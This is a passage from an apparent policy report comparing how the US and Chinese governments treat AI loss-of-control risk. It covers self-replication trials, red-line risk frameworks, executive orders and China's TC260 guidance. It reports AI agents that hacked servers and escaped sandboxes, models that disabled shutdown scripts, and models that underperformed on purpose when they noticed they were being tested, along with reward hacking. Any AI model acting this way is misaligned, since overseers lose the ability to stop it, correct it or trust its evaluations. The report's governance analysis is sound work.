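Tests under realistic conditions are closer to the actual concern than tests that order a model to replicate, but their results can be harder to interpret, as in Fudan's upgrade scenario. If the task rewards staying online, a model may copy itself because copying appears to be part of the task.

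*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* sets a stricter standard, under which loss of control emerges only when motive, capability and evasion of monitoring occur together. The main Fudan trials provide evidence only about capability. The framework paper scores 13 frontier models and finds moderate risk overall, with clear differences between systems. It too describes more realistic simulations as necessary.

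### Red lines and yellow lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a set of procedures for developers. It analyses each risk by the deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the capability that would enable harm. For example, a model that can install software on remote machines would pose little risk of replication inside a sealed test environment, but much more if a company used it as an agent with a cloud account.

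The framework's red lines are outcomes its authors consider unacceptable. Its yellow lines are early warnings that a developer should strengthen safety and security measures. A model that has not reached a yellow line is in the green zone.

In its 2025 report, the laboratory applied this scheme to seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, replication, and collusion between AI systems. It placed all the recent frontier models it tested in the green or yellow zones. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were yellow.

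Two Shanghai institutions thus published apparently opposite conclusions within eight months because they defined the red line differently. Fudan announced that ordinary open-weight models had crossed the red line on replication, by which it meant the ability to make a live copy when told to. The laboratory then found that no frontier model had crossed its own red line, which it defined as an unacceptable outcome, taking into account the setting and the source of the threat. American and Chinese officials could easily agree that no AI system may cross a red line on replication and later discover that they, too, define it differently.

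Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 report covers five areas and leaves out biological and chemical risks and collusion. It uses more complex cyberattack scenarios, tests whether models can persuade other models, and proposes measures to reduce the risks.

In the 2026 report's section on uncontrolled AI research, the laboratory focused on "mis-evolution", in which agents develop in harmful ways as they add to their own memory and tools. METR's work covers time horizons and research speed instead. Mis-evolution is a safety problem, but an American official could not tell from a reassuring result whether a Chinese model could help to build its successor.

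The framework, now at version 2.0, sets specific red lines for cyberattack, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026). Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 as a companion, adapts version 2.0 to open-weight models. Many of the original procedures depend on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release, and it can't do any of these once the weights are public.

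### Tracking risk over time

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which publishes regular comparisons of models. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of the platform's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, says Concordia started the platform because developers assess their own models without common standards or independent checks, and occasional outside tests don't follow changes over time. The platform covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four kinds of risk: cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss of control.

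In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that in the first quarter safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In July, Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform that produced these results at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may account for some of that increase, since changing the tests can raise an index.

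The platform uses a single organisation to compare American and Chinese models on the same scale, an advantage that neither government's own testing is likely to match soon. But it can't cover models that companies haven't released, such as the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a benchmark for frontier risks with a governance framework. It comes from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and most of its authors also belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a growing number of Chinese bodies that evaluate safety, but judged the science of measurement immature both in China and around the world.

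### What Chinese developers publish

Z.ai gave the clearest public warning about one of its own models in August 2026. It considered GLM-5.3 so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Z.ai also published scores for GLM-5.3, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. It was much weaker than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench and completing 130 attack-development tasks against 247 in a six-hour test. Z.ai also documented 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 open-source projects.

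These hacking results bear on replication because a model that has to break into a server to copy itself there needs a working attack. In August, the best Chinese open-weight models were still some way behind at producing one.

Z.ai's precautions were temporary. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the companies' most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai instead spent two weeks evaluating safety with vetted security partners and planned to release the weights afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic can tighten their registration systems after an incident, but Z.ai would be unable to recall the weights once they were published.

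In October 2026, Concordia AI described related work by two other Chinese developers. Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek had methods for reducing reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to earn a high score. DeepSeek's work is more relevant to loss of control because OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack partly on training that had rewarded cheating.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral did not answer the survey for the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking of nine companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute, an advocacy group, based its grades largely on public documents, so a company that does safety work privately would score badly. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company more than a C- for existential safety,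 the category that covers keeping control of very capable systems.

The open-weight framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November leaves loss of control out of its list of risks. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that loss of control is a greater risk when weights are released than when a model stays proprietary, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. The framework still adopts version 2.0's red and yellow lines, including those for loss of control. It also recommends more cautious triggers for testing before an open release, because the developer can't add safeguards afterwards.

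There is a case for including it now. A closed model has to get its weights past its developer's security before it can replicate, while an open-weight model's weights are already on public websites. The Fudan team chose open-weight models because their copies could run without the developer's server. Tse and colleagues themselves point out that developers can't see how people use such models, that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards, and that a flaw in one popular model, such as the ability to game monitoring, can spread to everything built on it.

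One argument for the omission is that the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware wherever they run, and people already run many copies of them legitimately. One more copy changes little unless it acts on its own and people can't find or stop it. Fudan's trials ended soon after the copy answered a greeting, so they can't show how often that would happen.

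## Does the US government treat loss of control as a real risk?

The main public documents behind US policy on frontier AI concentrate on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and flaws in foreign systems. They don't list loss of control among the risks agencies should test for. In 2026 the administration forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks and proposed that the United States and China notify each other of serious AI incidents. Both measures could help against an AI system that escapes human control, but officials have mostly described the danger as hostile people getting hold of powerful models.

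### The AI Action Plan and CAISI's mandate

Federal policy used to include loss of control as a risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of certain powerful models to report to the government, and defined those models partly by their potential to evade human control through deception. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes the Biden order as the forerunner of an "onerous regulatory regime".

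The plan comes closest to discussing loss of control in a passage on research. It acknowledges that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), "AI control systems" and resistance to attack. The stated reason is that the military can't easily use an unpredictable system where lives are at stake. This concern is about reliability, but a method for keeping a military model within its instructions might also help keep a commercial one under control.

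The White House plan lists cyberattacks, new security vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as national security risks of frontier models. Its introduction also calls for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks", a phrase broad enough to cover loss of control and almost any other risk.

The plan also argues that, because America leads in AI, the risks in its models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. If so, American officials can learn about future Chinese models by testing current American ones, and they may see less need for Chinese test results.

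CAISI's mandate dates from June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* told the centre to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves room for other risks, and after the July 2026 incidents it would be hard to argue that AI agents escaping a test environment is not a demonstrable one. But the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was still using the same list in November 2026. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which carries CAISI's new name, mostly replaces "AI" with "SI".

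The mandate includes looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, but it doesn't mention covert behaviour by American models. CAISI's staff still have some freedom to study related problems, and the centre has written on its research blog about AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a process for reviewing frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists describes this as the first federal review framework for such models and a shift in US policy.

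The process begins with a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

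The order doesn't mention loss of control, replication or autonomous research. Going by its text, a model that could greatly speed up AI research but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The benchmark would probably still catch many models that could replicate, because replication can require hacking. But it would measure only capability, not propensity.

The timing is also better suited to addressing misuse than loss of control. The 30 days come just before a developer gives outsiders access, which is when criminals or foreign spies might first get hold of the model. An uncontrolled model can do damage before then. OpenAI might never have submitted the main model behind the Hugging Face attack for this kind of review, since it was for internal use. The order allows developers to submit unfinished models but doesn't require them to.

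Another section of the order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This would suit a case against a criminal gang with a capable hacking model, but it fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. The agents chose that target themselves, and the main federal hacking law generally requires that a person acted knowingly or intentionally.

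Some of the order's measures would work against both human hackers and AI models. For example, the treasury secretary must form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. A server with fewer vulnerabilities is harder for a hacker to break into and harder for a model to copy itself onto.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (*The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy had requested information about the framework and went to court to enforce its request (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

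The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it bars developers from sharing models with other foreign governments. If it does, Chinese evaluators would need an exception to test a covered American model, though the two countries could still exchange test methods.

According to the Center for American Progress, the framework concerns general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This scope is broader than the order's cyber threshold and would include a model that was exceptional at research but not at hacking. It doesn't show what officials test for once they have access. They may be running replication tests in secret, or checking only for cyber and weapons risks.

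The framework also exempts Chinese open-weight models, as the Center for American Progress reports. CAISI can still examine those models under its separate mandate.

The framework is formally voluntary. The June order bars reading its review provisions as creating a mandatory licence, and Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from an existing statute. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to give CAISI early access to their models for reviews of cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

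In practice, the government has also used compulsion. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had, in effect, required companies to get approval before release.

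The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos is the best evidence that the administration will override a leading developer when a model alarms it. However, the process that led to the June order began in April, when Anthropic announced how well Mythos could hack, and security fears also prompted the action against Fable. Nothing in the public explanations suggests that officials expected either model to escape.

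By September the administration was again emphasising partnership. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from the same day, 29 September, announced an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. The government applies the new term to AI of every kind, so its use alone is not an official warning about machines that exceed human abilities.

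### What officials say

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in the September talks with China. In late August he previewed an agenda that included guardrails to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. The United States also wanted to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested that American and Chinese labs "police themselves" and share information, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

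An "AI-directed" attack on a bank could come from an agent sent by a gang or from one acting without instructions. A monitoring system might detect both, since the victim might not be able to tell them apart. Cooperation on cyberattacks could therefore give the two governments some warning of runaway systems, even if they discussed only criminals.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Bessent also proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. An escaped model could plausibly qualify. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House later announced that the two countries had agreed on a channel for incidents, but didn't define "incident."

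Bessent rejected a pause in AI development on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His argument was about what China would do, and he did not deny that faster development might be dangerous. The Center for American Progress sees an optimistic interpretation, in which Chinese cooperation could change the American position, and a pessimistic one, in which it would not. Shared test results could not settle which is correct, because they would show how dangerous the models are but not whether China would stop building them.

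Trump has been more dismissive in public. He told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that China's position was the same, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" This reference to the Department of Justice matches the June order's emphasis on prosecution. Prosecution can punish people who misuse a model, but only after the harm is done, and it can't be used against the model itself.

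Trump maintained this position in November. At talks in Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has been more open to talks. Stan reports that Kratsios wrote in September that the United States was committed to dialogue on superintelligence, but that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An exchange of test methods between two institutes seems compatible with this position, because it gives no foreign body power over American companies. An agreement requiring developers in both countries to stop at a set level of risk would be much harder to reconcile with it.

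### Congress

The clearest federal text on loss of control is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would run a testing programme for advanced models, and developers could not deploy a model without taking part. The programme would have to assess the likelihood of "loss-of-control scenarios".

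The senators define such a scenario broadly, to include a system that breaks its operators' rules, acts beyond its intended scope or subverts a shutdown mechanism. OpenAI's agents would have met this definition in July 2026, though not the stricter one in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*. The June order created the first federal review framework, so Congress had not enacted the bill by then.

Congress has passed a narrower measure. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which sets military policy, requires the Pentagon to form a steering committee on future AI, including artificial general intelligence (systems that match people across most kinds of mental work). The committee must study rivals' progress and develop a policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist today, including how to reduce their risks. The measure concerns the military's own use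 of AI and doesn't require anyone to test a commercial model for loss of control.

Two other bills respond to the secrecy around frontier models. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. That might matter for cooperation with China, since Congress could compare what it had been told about an incident with what the administration told Beijing.

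After the July attacks, some members of Congress demanded hearings, and state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI. In September, the Center for American Progress said it was unclear whether the federal government was investigating the company. Illinois has gone further than Congress on audits, with a law that takes effect in January 2027 and requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

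### Accepting the risk, or guarding against misuse?

One interpretation is that the US government treats the risk as real in practice but avoids the term "loss of control". The administration came to office opposed to AI regulation and removed the word "safety" from CAISI's name, so its officials have a political reason to discuss hackers and national security instead. The Center for American Progress suggests that Bessent's remarks about non-state actors may have been an indirect reference to loss of control. The funding priorities for control research and the proposal for incident notifications are consistent with this interpretation.

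The other interpretation is that officials consider AI dangerous mainly when the wrong people have it. This explains the government's choice of the NSA to decide which models to review, the focus on prosecution and the lists of weapons. It doesn't explain why Chinese open-weight models are exempt from review, since criminals can download them and remove their safeguards. The exemption followed heavy resistance from American technology companies, which suggests that commercial pressure also shaped the policy.

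If the government had been thinking only about misuse, the July incidents gave it a reason to change its approach. In September, Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. Yet CAISI's list of risks was the same in November 2026 as in June 2025, and the president was still arguing against new rules. The secret framework may contain tests that would change this assessment, but on the public evidence, concern about misuse explains US policy better than quiet acceptance that loss of control is a real risk.

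An American official could still begin a shared assessment without winning that argument in Washington. Testing whether an agent can break out of a sandbox or into a protected server is already cybersecurity work, and CAISI has a mandate for it. A joint test of whether models sabotage their work or resist being switched off would be harder to justify, because no public document clearly assigns that task to anyone.

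## Does the Chinese government treat loss of control as a real risk?

Chinese official texts discuss loss of control much more openly than American ones. A standards committee under China's internet regulator has warned about self-replicating AI since 2024, and President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control on at least three occasions in 2026. But these warnings appear in speeches and voluntary guidance. The rules that Chinese developers must follow mainly cover the content their models produce. None of the published rules clearly requires a developer to test whether a model can copy itself or resist being switched off.

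### From the 2023 initiative to the Politburo

Chinese officials were writing about human control of AI before the current alarm. In 2021, an expert body under the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025).

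Xi made a similar call to other countries in October 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a non-binding diplomatic statement. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on governing AI risks from the government-linked China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), highlights the initiative's call to keep improving the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. "Controllability" is so general here that it could refer to a model escaping human control or to a faulty self-driving car.

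In July 2024, the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social goals, called for "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Ministries are expected to act on plenum decisions, although they aren't laws. Singer and colleagues call this one the party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to that time. The decision didn't specify which risks the system should address, but it put the goal alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu Province then interpreted the goal in the *People's Daily* as including research on "frontier safety technology".

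Xi went further at a Politburo study session in April 2025. He said AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for new laws and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. These remarks weren't law either, but Xi was addressing China's most senior officials rather than a foreign audience.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The detailed warnings come from the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's AI standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* in September 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) identifies it as the first of these texts with an explicit loss-of-control scenario, in which a future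 AI obtains outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control.

Version 2.0, from September 2025, kept the scenario and added that it might result from "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" (translated in Jiang (2025), *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). In this scenario, an AI system replicates itself as part of its own attempt to gain power. The Fudan researchers had demonstrated much less, since their models mostly copied themselves because someone told them to.

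The new version also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An appendix calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that TC260 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A one-click shutdown would be useful against a misbehaving agent on a company's own servers, but it wouldn't stop a copy that had already reached somebody else's, as in the replication scenario.

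Version 2.0 grades AI risks by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. An advanced agent that runs part of a national power grid would rate highly on all three. An unreleased research model with a few dozen users might rate highly only on intelligence, yet most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a model of this kind. The overall grade would depend on how the factors are combined, which TC260 left to regulators in each sector. Ten days after releasing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

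Developers can legally ignore version 2.0, which the official announcement called a "technical document" of the standards committee (translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI risk framework that NIST published in January 2023, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it, and some were in force by October 2025. Those standards covered labelling AI-generated content, so they show that the framework can lead to binding rules, but not that rules on loss of control will follow.

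### Version 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributed it to "the Chinese government", but formally it is guidance from a standards committee, written with the regulator's help.

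The earlier versions described loss of control as a future possibility, but TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes parts of it as already happening. According to its preface, AI has begun to show a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves. The preface calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of development will exceed what people can predict and control. This is essentially the worry about autonomous AI research, which is missing from the American order of June 2026.

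The section on model safety lists behaviours that earlier sections described in laboratory tests. To complete a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators or hide its real abilities. TC260 gives three examples from industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when a user ordered a shutdown, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script.
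- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores.

The last example closely matches OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, although TC260 doesn't name any company. Chinese standards writers are apparently already using evidence that American developers chose to publish, without any agreement between the governments. They also conclude that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable, which Anthropic and METR would recognise.

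Preventing loss of control competes with other goals in the same text. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" of AI governance, ahead of preventing risks. Its list of inherent safety risks includes unnamed countries' use of export controls to cut off China's supply of chips and software. But TC260 also calls for research into common principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, which is close to an invitation to discuss them with other countries.

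Companies have some reason to follow the guidance even though it's voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators could use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (interview carried by the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

The testing that would support such supervision is incomplete. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a researcher from one of the institutes that drafted the framework described a system of company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre acknowledged that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards. He did not mention replication or resistance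 to shutdown. If basic tests of safeguards are still missing, routine tests for loss of control are probably further away.

### Xi's statements in 2026

Xi devoted one of the four parts of his July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to safety (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). He urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control" and to establish laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

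Xi's 2025 Politburo remarks also included those four measures. Two months after the Shanghai speech, TC260 included them in version 3.0's principle on preventing loss of control, along with the phrase about human control. Chinese officials routinely repeat the leader's language, so the repetition doesn't prove that anyone was newly worried. But an official who wants to work on loss of control can now cite Xi.

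At the White House on 24 September, Xi spoke of a "capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and again said that AI development should always be under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries, in contrast to Trump's position. Euronews reported that Xi called for human control again at the Shenzhen talks in November.

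Xi did not explain in any of these quoted remarks what human control would require. It could mean that an operator can always switch a model off, that the model never produces forbidden content, or that a person approves each military strike. Xi has not publicly proposed a test or threshold for any of these. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, said in early September that Beijing had yet to set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for the AI dialogue. Xi's statements are compatible with a shared assessment of loss of control but don't commit China to one.

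### What the law requires

The Cybersecurity Law is a national statute, so it has more legal force than anything described so far. China's legislature approved amendments to it in October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*. The new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It doesn't require developers to test for anything, but it gives regulators a firmer basis for requiring tests later.

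The amendments also raised the maximum penalties. According to Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments*, the CAC often calls companies in for interviews before imposing formal penalties, which gives them a chance to fix the problem. The public record of penalties may therefore understate how much pressure regulators apply.

Separate rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, require providers to carry out safety evaluations of their models, which Singer and colleagues describe as focused primarily on preventing politically sensitive content. A 2024 technical document from TC260, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, explains how the evaluations work. It lists 31 kinds of risk, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of commercial or personal rights. The evaluator asks the model questions from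 a bank of at least 2,000 and checks whether enough of the answers are acceptable.

The same document advises providers to watch for AI that may be able to deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, but doesn't set a test for any of these abilities. A question bank could not measure them well, because a model might answer all 2,000 questions acceptably and still be able to install itself on another server, as the models in the Fudan experiments did once the researchers gave them the tools.

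Guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other bodies jointly issued in May 2026 come closer to addressing loss of control. They call on developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and say that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments, so outside testing is evidently not a general requirement.

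"Operational loss of control" would cover an agent that deleted a company's files against instructions, a much more ordinary problem than a model spreading across the internet. But being able to interrupt an agent is useful in both cases, so a regulator that checked whether companies could actually do it would learn something about the more serious risk.

The law is weakest for open-weight releases. The 2023 rules apply only to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China. A company that runs a chatbot has to have it reviewed, but the rules don't clearly cover posting a model's weights online for download. TC260 warned in version 2.0 of its framework that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and added in version 3.0 that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy. Sheehan and Singer found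 version 2.0's response unsatisfying because it only called for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

Recent releases suggest that developers still make most of these decisions themselves. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks as a precaution, on its own initiative. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a UK AISI testing sandbox, according to The Straits Times. Moonshot still published the weights of a stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less than three months later, though Chinese regulators may have examined the new model privately.

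Spending would be a useful measure of how serious the government is, but it doesn't publish a separate budget for work on loss of control. Much of the relevant research takes place at institutes that also build models, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, so their total budgets are a poor guide to safety spending. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States. China's nearly 1,000 large language models (Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026) make evaluation harder, though only a few are likely to need expensive tests for replication.

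A broader AI law could eventually change this. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, said at a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into such a law, but binding requirements on developers could still be years away.

### Why Beijing issues these warnings

Some of the warnings are probably meant to improve China's standing abroad. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions of AI. Xi made all three of his 2026 statements at international events, and he gives up little by calling for human control while the American president rejects limits on AI.

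Diplomacy doesn't explain the Politburo remarks, though, or the framework's level of technical detail. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was aimed mainly at a domestic audience, even though TC260 also published it in English. TC260 released it during Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, when it could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly. Version 3.0 followed the same pattern and added an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which is unlikely to have been written purely for diplomats.

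The party's concern for its own power explains more. Sheehan and Singer suggest that the party fears AI could escape human control, and "therefore the party's". This fits the strictest rules' focus on political content. It also fits a 13 September article in which the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. He was worried about a foreign capability, as are American officials who worry about Chinese models and hackers.

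Fear for the regime and fear of runaway AI can easily go together. A party that insists on supervising every powerful institution has good reason to worry about a system that nobody supervises. Which fear is stronger matters less for whether Chinese officials take loss of control seriously than for what they would share. Officials concerned mainly about runaway AI would want foreign test results and might offer their own in exchange. Security officials concerned mainly about the regime might want the same foreign results but treat evidence about Chinese models as a state secret.

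Some Chinese experts also seem concerned about loss of control for its own sake. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from May 2026, summarises proposals by several Chinese experts to discuss loss of control in talks with the United States. One of them, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, listed it alongside cyberattacks and AI-enabled fraud. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial security problems. These views aren't government policy, but they help shape the domestic debate.

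Working officials appear less worried. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial talks, found that Chinese policymakers and industry figures still focused mainly on issues such as chip restrictions, model registration and content compliance, while the Americans in the talks focused on catastrophic risks and loss of control. This contrast is almost the reverse of the one in the two governments' public documents, but the Americans were mostly independent experts whose priorities their own government had not adopted either.

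The evidence suggests that Chinese officials consider loss of control a real risk but not yet an urgent one. They have written about it in increasing detail for two years, for domestic as well as foreign readers, and have updated their account to include the 2026 incidents. But they have not yet put the burden of addressing it on developers. A rule requiring Chinese companies to test models for replication before publishing the weights would be much stronger evidence of concern than another speech, because it would slow down companies the government is trying to help.

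A Chinese institute that wanted to test jointly for deception or resistance to shutdown could already cite version 3.0 of the framework to justify the work, while CAISI has no equally clear text to cite. But the framework is only guidance, so the institute would still need a ministry's permission before sharing anything with Americans.

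## Do "safety", "security" and "loss of control" mean the same in Chinese and English?

The Chinese and English terms overlap but don't match. Chinese has one everyday word for both safety and security, and its usual term for loss of control also covers ordinary malfunctions and terrorists gaining weapons knowledge. In September 2026 the White House started calling AI "super intelligence". China said it respected the label but did not say it would adopt it. Experts from the two countries have written glossaries to reduce the confusion. Defining each risk by a task that a model either completes or doesn't would reduce the confusion further, but the two governments would still have to agree on which tasks matter.

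### The Chinese words

| Word | Pronunciation | Literal meaning | Usual English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全 | ānquán | peaceful + whole | safety, or security |
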